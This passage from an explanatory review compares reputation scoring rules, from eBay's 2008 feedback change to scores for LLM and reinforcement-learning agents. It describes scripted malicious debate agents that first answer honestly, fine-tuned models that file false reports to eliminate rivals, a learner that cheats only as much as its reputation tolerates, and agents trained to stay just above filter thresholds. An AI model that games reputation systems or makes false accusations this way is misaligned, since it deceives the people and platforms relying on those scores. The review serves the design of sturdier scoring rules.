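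With market shares unchanged, better conduct would have reduced the rate from 7% to 4.6%. That is 57% of the improvement, which leaves 43% for selection, the shift in market shares. Calculated in the other order, with conduct unchanged, selection would have reduced the rate only to 6%, or 24% of the improvement. Neither order is more correct, so Hui and colleagues report both.

| Measure of bad sales | Share due to selection | Share due to better conduct |
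|---|---|---|
| Low detailed ratings | 75–77% | 23–25% |
| Negative or neutral ratings | 49–60% | 40–51% |
| Complaints | 60–70% | 30–40% |

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of selection. Klein and colleagues looked mainly for sellers who disappeared. Hui and colleagues also count bad sellers who keep their accounts but sell less. They consider this essential on eBay because people who give up a business there often return to sell something like an old phone. Before the change, sellers sold about 18 fewer items in a six-month period for each time they had retaliated in the previous one; after the change, they sold more than 70 fewer.

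The samples also differ. Klein and colleagues chose their sellers a year before the change, so those still active when it happened had already lasted a year and were less likely than most to leave. Their estimate is also imprecise. About 1.2% of sellers were leaving each month, and a rise of a third in that rate would fall within the margin of error. When Hui and colleagues applied their own method to Klein and colleagues' data, selection accounted for 48 to 58% of the improvement.

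That result is hard to reconcile with Klein and colleagues' finding that activity didn't fall, even among the worse-rated half of sellers. Business may have moved away from a few very bad sellers without changing the average for that half. Good sellers may also have been gaining business relative to bad ones before the change. Hui and colleagues' basic calculation compares the three months before the change with the three months after, so it counts any such trend as an effect of the new rule. But when they allowed for trends by predicting each seller's sales and quality from the previous year, selection still accounted for at least 61% of the improvement, and for more than 90% on one measure.

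Their evidence on sellers leaving altogether is weaker. The estimated rise in the exit rate is 1.6% or 16.5%, depending on whether a seller counts as gone after three months without a sale or after six. They also say they can't rule out the influence of other changes at eBay or in the wider economy.

I find the case for a large selection effect persuasive, though not the exact percentages. Both groups found that individual sellers improved, so the threat of a bad rating affects conduct. But the condition for honesty measures only this threat, so a marketplace that judged its scoring rule by that condition alone could miss half the benefit of honest ratings.

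eBay didn't change the weights of ratings in 2008. It made a bad sale more likely to produce a bad rating, which strengthens the incentive under every scheme at once.

### Buyers who leave without a word

Under the new rule, sellers no longer had a reason to wait before rating buyers, and buyers no longer needed to leave a positive rating to get one in return. As a side effect, the share of electronics buyers who left feedback fell from 68% to 62%.

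Buyers who leave no rating are less satisfied than those who do. Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, found that only 0.39% of more than 44 million American eBay sales in October 2011 received a negative rating. Buyers opened formal disputes over more than 1% of the sales, although a dispute takes much more effort than a rating. Fear of retaliation may still have discouraged negative ratings three years after eBay banned negative ratings of buyers. Nosko and Tadelis cite news reports of a seller who phoned a buyer with threats and of a buyer who faced a lawsuit over a negative rating.

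The average seller in the data had 99.3% positive ratings, and the median seller had 100%. A score of 98% put a seller in the bottom tenth, so about nine in ten sellers were between 0.96 and 1 on the scale from −1 to 1. If prices were proportional to the score, nearly all of these sellers would charge about the same, whatever weights the marketplace used.

Suppose one seller makes 120 sales and another makes 150. Each receives 99 positive ratings and one negative, so both have a total of 98 and an average of 99%. The measure from the search experiment described earlier, which divides positives by all sales, gives the first seller 82.5% and the second 66%. If the ratings arrived in the same order, the two sellers would also have the same EWMA, because no weighting of the ratings can account for sales that buyers didn't rate.

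The average seller scored 64% on this measure, and scores varied far more than the official percentages. Sellers with higher scores were less likely to cause a dispute, a negative rating or low stars. Buyers whose seller was in the top quarter were about four percentage points more likely to buy on eBay again within 180 days than buyers whose seller was in the bottom quarter. The effect on returning to the same seller was half as large.

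After bad sales, eBay lost customers whom the seller would probably never have seen again anyway. Cheated buyers in the laboratory also became warier of all sellers. eBay's loss was greatest when the buyer was new. A seller's quality had about 16 times as much influence on whether a buyer returned after a third purchase as after a thousandth. Ordinary scores count complaints from new and experienced buyers equally, so they don't make sellers take more care with new buyers, whom a marketplace is most likely to lose.

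eBay tried to act on this in the search experiment, which covered a tenth of its American traffic for less than three weeks in the winter of 2011–12. Sellers had little time to respond, so the experiment doesn't show whether using the same measure permanently would make them more honest.

Deterrence also weakens when buyers don't leave ratings. In the running example, suppose that 65% of satisfied buyers leave a rating but only 39% of cheated buyers do, roughly the ratio of negative ratings to disputes in October 2011. If the marketplace ignores unrated sales, the highest λ that keeps a seller with a perfect score honest falls from 0.972 to about 0.89.

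The deterrent may be weaker than this. Nosko and Tadelis followed a group of new buyers and found that 3.39% of their purchases ended in a dispute, a negative rating or low stars. If that is the real rate of bad sales, only about one in nine leads to a negative rating. Under an EWMA or a window, a seller who cheated would then lose at most about 0.32 and gain 0.70. Many of those bad sales were probably honest mistakes, though, and a buyer who has lost money is more likely to complain than one whose parcel came late.

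### When ratings drift upwards

Ratings can also become more generous over time. Hui and colleagues cite a study by Horton and Golden of oDesk, a freelance marketplace now called Upwork. Average ratings rose more than improvements in the freelancers' work could explain, and Horton and Golden attributed this to strong disincentives to leaving bad ratings.

Rating inflation affects the three schemes differently. Under a lifetime average, a freelancer who started when clients were stricter still carries the lower ratings from that period and looks worse than an equally good newcomer. An EWMA or a recent window gradually brings everyone's score into line with the current standard. Neither helps if nearly everyone now gets full marks, because an honest sale and a mediocre one then produce the same rating.

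### No direct comparison

None of the experiments or field studies described here compares a cumulative score, a lifetime average and an EWMA. The 2008 change affected who could leave a bad rating, and the search experiment was about how to handle missing ratings. In the experiment by Bolton and colleagues, buyers saw a total and a dated list together.

The closest test is a 2002 laboratory experiment by Claudia Keser, which Bolton and colleagues describe. Showing traders only their partner's latest rating significantly increased trust and honesty. Showing the whole distribution of past ratings made trade more efficient, but only in the middle phase of the game. This partly supports Dellarocas's result that a single recent rating can provide most of the benefit of a full rating history, though Keser's traders could meet the same partner more than once, which makes cooperation easier.

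In Bolton and colleagues' laboratory, buyers corrected badly weighted scores for themselves, but they had the seller's dated history on screen when they decided. Marketplace buyers may not do the same. According to Hui and colleagues, only about one in a thousand eBay buyers who opened a listing went on to the seller's own page. The rest saw little more than the headline figures, so the weights behind those figures matter more on a real marketplace than the laboratory results suggest.

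A new experiment could use Bolton and colleagues' market and change only the reputation score that buyers see, but it would have to run much longer. Each of their participants was a seller only 15 times, and in the running example a lifetime average keeps sellers honest for the first 39 sales. Google and Shopify's switch from lifetime averages to recent ratings may offer a better test, because the developers affected already had long records when the rule changed.

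## Reputation scores among software agents

The human studies don't compare scoring rules directly. This comparison is easy to run with software agents, because a researcher can replay the same decisions under each rule. Such a test shows how well a score identifies reliable agents, but not how well it works as an incentive, because decisions already recorded can't change in response to the score.

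### Three scoring rules in the same debate

In a multi-agent debate, several language models answer the same question and a program combines their answers into one. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten agents, up to three of them malicious. The test had 100 questions in each of three areas: competition maths, programming and recognising emotions in text. Some malicious agents gave wrong answers from the start, while others answered honestly for the first 30 questions.

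After every question, a small language model trained to recognise correct answers gave each agent a mark between 0 and 1. The agents didn't rate each other. The marks went into the agents' reputation scores, which determined how much each agent's next answer counted and which seven agents took part.

The scores included an EWMA with λ = 0.85 and the beta score without forgetting, which is close to a lifetime average. Zhang and colleagues also adapted EigenTrust, an algorithm that normally combines participants' ratings of one another. With a single rater, it amounts to a running total of good marks minus bad ones, with a minimum of zero. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were correct, including for MiniRep, Zhang and colleagues' own system.

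| Method | Maths, no attack | Maths, attacked | Programming, no attack | Programming, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 59.3 | 43.8 | 79.5 | 51.8 |
| Running total (EigenTrust) | 56.0 | 42.0 | 76.5 | 77.9 |
| Beta score without forgetting | 55.3 | 54.4 | 76.8 | 73.9 |
| EWMA | 54.8 | 53.9 | 77.5 | 74.7 |
| MiniRep | 66.8 | 62.0 | 77.8 | 78.2 |

Using an EWMA instead of a score close to a lifetime average changed the results by less than one percentage point. Under attack, both scores beat equal votes by about 10 points in maths and more than 20 in programming, but without attackers both did two to five points worse.

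Under attack, the running total did better than either of the other schemes in programming and much worse in maths. Running totals usually have the fault of rewarding volume, but that can't happen here because every agent answers every question. The total exaggerates differences between agents. If one agent's marks average 0.8 and another's 0.6, the first agent's total is three times the second's, but its average is only a third higher. In maths, the marks were probably too low for this to help. The marking model gave a poor mark to nearly half of the answers that contained no attack, so most totals may have stayed at zero, and when all totals are zero, every agent has an equal vote. The total's results in maths are close to those of equal votes, which fits this explanation.

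Discounting old marks should matter most against attackers who begin honestly. If an agent gets 30 perfect marks and then nothing but zeros, its EWMA falls below 0.6 after four bad answers, but its beta score does so only after 20. On programming questions, with a pool of mostly strong models, the EWMA beat the beta score in three of the four versions of this attack and tied in the fourth. The margins were only one to three questions in a hundred, so this is weak evidence for the expected advantage.

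### Judging the answer as well as the agent

Zhang and colleagues doubt that past performance is enough to judge an agent's reputation. They argue that older reputation systems, and newer ones for AI agents such as the Dynamic Reputation Filtering framework of Lou and colleagues, rest on the assumption that good behaviour shows up in outcomes. In a debate, the only visible outcome is the combined answer, which doesn't show what each agent contributed.

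MiniRep therefore grades each answer before counting it. An agent with an excellent record still loses most of its influence on a question if its answer looks wrong and shows signs of manipulation. MiniRep also keeps a long-run average and a recent score. The recent score has a retention factor of 0.70 when quality drops and 0.92 otherwise, so it falls quickly and rises slowly, as under the two-rate rule.

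MiniRep was already 7.5 points ahead of the best rival in maths without attackers, so most of its lead there does not come from resisting attacks. Its performance fell by 4.8 points under attack, compared with 0.9 for the beta score. Its detector caught only about a third of the malicious answers in maths and a tenth in programming. Since Zhang and colleagues compared whole systems, their results don't separate the value of an agent's record from the value of checking its current answer.

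MiniRep also limits the influence of copies. The combined weight of agents built on the same model grows very slowly with their number. Three equal copies count as 1.11 agents, and by the same formula a hundred would count as 2.35. This works only if the system can identify which agents share a model, and Zhang and colleagues assume that it can.

The attackers follow scripts and do not learn from experience, although in one type of attack the script uses MiniRep's current scores to choose which malicious agents to activate. The results therefore show how well a score detects known kinds of bad agents, but not how agents would behave if they were trying to beat it.

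### Scoring the accusers

Ye and Steinhardt use a score to decide whose accusations to take seriously. Their language-model agents market products, run rival chatbots or fish in a shared lake, and half of them are bad actors. Any agent can report another for breaking the rules. Under the simplest mechanism, the platform removes every agent that someone reports, so an agent can easily get rid of a competitor by reporting it falsely. Models fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code began filing such false reports in the marketing and chatbot settings, although their training had nothing to do with reporting. In the fishery, their reports were mostly accurate, probably because other agents' overfishing hurt them too.

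RepVote, one of the mechanisms that Ye and Steinhardt designed in response, gives each reporter a beta score that starts at two thirds.

1. Each report adds the reporter's score to a tally against the accused agent.
2. When the tally reaches two thirds, a small language model investigates.
3. Its verdict counts as a true or false report on the record of everyone who contributed to the tally.

A single report from a newcomer is enough to start an investigation. After one false report, the newcomer's score falls to one half, and a second report is then needed to start another investigation.

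A reporter can keep some influence by mixing true and false reports. With one true report for every two false ones, the score never falls below one third, so two reports are always enough. If false reports count three times as much as true ones, the same mixture eventually lowers the score to about one seventh, and five reports are needed. The investigation still protects the accused, but each false accusation gives the investigating model another chance to make a mistake.

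Ye and Steinhardt compared each mechanism with random removal, which scores 1 on their measure. In the chatbot setting with fine-tuned bad actors, removing every reported agent scored 1.10. Investigating every report without keeping records scored 1.89, and the version with escalating penalties scored 2.39, both better than RepVote's 1.41. In the fishery, however, RepVote scored 7.65 and the escalating version scored 4.47.

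Another tested rule removed any reporter whose accusation failed the investigation. It worked very well among chatbots explicitly instructed to abuse the reporting system, scoring 6.83. Against the fine-tuned chatbots it scored 0.72, worse than random removal, because honest agents also file mistaken reports and the investigating model makes errors.

All these figures measure filtering, meaning which agents the platform removed. They don't show whether the score made any agent report more truthfully. The incentive to do so is weak in any case, because a false report under RepVote reduces the reporter's influence but not its income. The wording of the prompt clearly affected false reporting in the marketing and chatbot settings, while the number of competitors made no meaningful difference. This supports the earlier doubt about whether language models weigh gains and losses as the condition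 for honesty requires.

### Good work brings more work

A reputation score can reward good work by bringing an agent more tasks. In *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a system that assigns tasks to GPT-4 agents according to their reputation, skills and current workload. Feedback on each agent's performance updates its reputation. Over 50 simulated rounds, task completion and the agents' returns improved, and the agents began to specialise.

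This improvement, like eBay's after 2008, could have two causes. The agents may have done better work, or the system may have become better at matching agents to tasks. An experiment could separate the two by updating scores as usual but assigning tasks at random. If quality still rose, better matching could not be the reason.

Software agents can also change their identities easily unless registration is expensive. In this system, each agent generates its own cryptographic keys and registers under a blockchain address. The registration program rejects an address that is already in use, but an agent can generate another pair of keys and register again under a new address.

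### When the score is part of the reward

Agents that learn by trial and reward provide a more direct test of incentives because they change their behaviour. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) had 15 of them play a Prisoner's Dilemma in random groups of five each round. An agent gains 1 by defecting, whatever the others do. The agents rate each other by a fixed rule that gives +1 for cooperating and −1 for defecting against an observer who cooperated. Each keeps an exponentially weighted opinion of the others and can share it with its neighbours. An agent's reputation is an average of the group's recent opinions.

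The agents learned to defect without reputation but cooperated in about 95% of rounds with it. Much of this difference arises because Wu and Silva add each agent's reputation, which runs from −1 to 1, directly to the reward the agent learns from. Among cooperators, an agent that always cooperates gets 3 (2 from the game plus 1 from its reputation), while one that always defects gets 2 (3 from the game minus 1 through its reputation). Cooperating therefore brings a higher reward even if no other agent ever acts on a reputation.

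In this experiment, v and g in the condition for honesty are both 1 and the price is linear, so the discounted weights need to reach only 0.5. The experiment shows that learning agents can find the behaviour the condition predicts. It is weaker evidence that agents will punish a bad reputation, because the agents in it did not have to do so.

How widely agents shared their opinions made little difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it mattered more in a second game, in which ten agents harvest apples that stop growing back in any area they strip bare. The average return was about 50 without reputation and more than 110 with it. Sharing opinions with everyone produced the highest average return but the least equal distribution. Wu and Silva suggest that everyone then targeted any agent with a bad reputation, which made it hard for that agent to recover. All the agents shared their opinions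 truthfully, and Wu and Silva acknowledge that strategic agents might spread false ones.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also counted the score towards the reward in *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*. They simulated 40,000 agents on a grid, each playing a Prisoner's Dilemma with four neighbours. The simulation itself updates the scores, which run from 0 to 100. In the basic version, cooperating adds 1 and defecting subtracts 1. A stricter version subtracts 3 when an agent with a score of 50 or more defects, and adds 3 when one with a score below 50 cooperates.

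The stricter version led to more cooperation, and the effect was larger when low-scoring agents experimented more than high-scoring ones. With Li and colleagues' settings, an agent 50 points below its neighbours' average tries a random action about 12% of the time, and one 50 points above does so about 0.3% of the time. Low-scoring agents can then discover that cooperation restores their reputation, and high-scoring agents rarely damage theirs by accident.

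The asymmetry may not explain the whole effect, though. Cooperating instead of defecting makes a difference of two points to the score in the basic version and four in the stricter one, at every level, so the stakes are also twice as high for everyone. A symmetric rule with steps of 2 would be a fairer comparison.

The stricter version also allows less cheating, since an agent with a high score can hold it steady while defecting one time in four, compared with one time in two under the basic version. But these agents couldn't have learned such a pattern, because they choose each move based only on their own previous move. They can't decide to cheat when their score is high and behave when it is low, so the experiment doesn't test the strategy that most threatens a scoring rule.

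When the reward depended only on reputation, nearly all the agents cooperated. At intermediate weights on reputation, cooperation levelled off at about 60% as the temptation to defect grew.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation assimilation mechanism for sustaining cooperation*, also raise and lower scores by fixed steps, but first mix each agent's score with the average of its neighbours' scores. Their agents copy the behaviour of neighbours with higher payoffs instead of learning from their own rewards. A group also earns more from the same contributions if the agent at its centre has a high score. Cooperation survived even in a severe dilemma, provided this bonus was large and agents strongly preferred to copy neighbours with high scores.

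A strategic agent could exploit the mixing of its own score with its neighbours' scores. In the first experiments, an agent's old score and its neighbours' average count equally, and each defection subtracts 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. An agent that always defects therefore settles at 90 if all its neighbours have perfect scores.

### Agents that make up their own ratings

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, keep reputation out of the reward. They point out that an earlier method, which multiplies an agent's reward by a factor that rises with its reputation, discourages helping when the partner gives nothing back. The helper's reward is then negative, and a good reputation makes the loss larger.

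Song and colleagues' own agents play a donation game in which the donor can pay 0.3 to give a partner 0.5. Each agent learns how to rate others and how to act on the ratings, guided only by its earnings. It draws on gossip from its neighbours and on its last two encounters with the same partner. In groups of ten, these agents cooperated more than agents trained by the two comparison methods. Learners without a reputation system ended up defecting. Cooperation fell when Song and colleagues removed the gossip, and it never emerged when they removed the ratings based on direct experience.

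One experiment comes close to testing a strategic agent against a fixed scoring rule. Song and colleagues placed a single learner among nine agents with preset behaviour. Seven of the nine based their decisions to cooperate partly or wholly on reputation, and the other two cooperated with everyone. The agents that used reputation raised their opinion of a partner by 0.25 after cooperation and lowered it by 0.25 after defection, within fixed limits. Ignoring the effects of gossip, a partner can defect half the time under this rule without losing its standing, as it can under a cumulative score.

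The learner cooperated reliably with the agents that paid attention to reputation. It took advantage of the two that didn't by cooperating with them slightly less. According to Song and colleagues, it didn't cheat them every time because the other agents would have found out. It had learned to behave well, but also roughly how much it could cheat before its reputation suffered too much.

When all ten agents were learners, they developed odd norms. In a fully connected group, agents tended to defect against partners they had previously cooperated with and to cooperate with those they had defected against. They didn't have to agree on what a rating meant, so one agent might treat 0.7 as good and another might not. Such ratings can support cooperation within the group that learned them, but a marketplace couldn't publish them as scores for newcomers to use.

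### Registries for agent feedback

Developers are already building systems to store ratings of AI agents. ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, includes a Reputation Registry, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a standard interface for posting and retrieving feedback. Such an interface does not by itself determine how scores are calculated. Other projects calculate scores from agents' behaviour and feedback. Two services could therefore calculate quite different scores from the same ratings, and one service's scores might deter cheating while the other's do not.

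Babylon, an open-source project whose formula Zhang and colleagues tested, bases a fifth of its reputation score only on how many tasks an agent has done, up to 50. An agent can therefore earn 20 points out of 100 just by taking part, which brings back the main weakness of a cumulative score.

The ratings themselves may be a bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues say that the feedback in existing registries is "rarely grounded in verifiable interactions". If operators can easily praise their own agents, no choice of weights will fix that.

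### When the seller is a program

Software sellers, unlike human ones, are easy to copy, and this affects every scoring rule. An operator can run a hundred copies of an agent under separate names, let each build a modest record, and then use them one at a time to cheat buyers, abandoning each copy afterward. Scoring the operator would prevent this, because a cheat by one copy would lower the price buyers pay for all of them, but it requires proof of who runs each agent. MiniRep's cap on copies protects a vote, but it would not stop a copy from cheating a buyer and disappearing.

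Software agents can also trade very quickly. At 1,000 trades an hour, an agent makes the 22 honest sales that bring an EWMA with λ = 0.9 back to 0.98 in about 80 seconds. If price is linear in the score, cheating still costs the agent as much as it would at a slower pace, because it makes those 22 sales at a lower price. But a buyer who checks scores once a day would probably never see the drop. If ratings arrive an hour late and buyers only require a minimum score, the agent can cheat 1,000 of them before the first bad rating arrives. A cap on unrated deals is therefore especially important for fast traders, and it makes more sense to let their ratings fade with time than with the number of trades.

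An operator can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and the old ratings then describe a program that no longer exists. Suppose an agent with 10,000 good ratings starts cheating on every sale. After 1,000 cheats, its lifetime average is still 0.82, whereas an EWMA with λ = 0.9 falls below zero after seven. A new model can also be worse by accident. All its copies then fail together and produce clustered bad ratings, which the noise formula does not account for. A marketplace could start a fresh record for each new version, but an operator could then shed a bad score by releasing an update.

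An operator who knows the formula can train an agent to exploit it. Hazard and Singh's program found profitable sequences of cheating by searching, and the learner in Song and colleagues' experiment found some opportunities to cheat without being told to look for them. The filtering results are the least likely to hold up against trained agents, because they come from attackers who follow a script or don't know how the score works. A trained agent would learn to stay just above the filter's threshold.

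The condition for honesty should carry over better, since an agent trained to maximise profit is closer to the seller it describes than most people are. It may carry over less well to a language model that is only following a prompt. In either case, a marketplace can look for weaknesses in its scoring rule before launch by training its own agents to exploit it, leaving them free to cheat, to time their cheating by their score and to return under new names.
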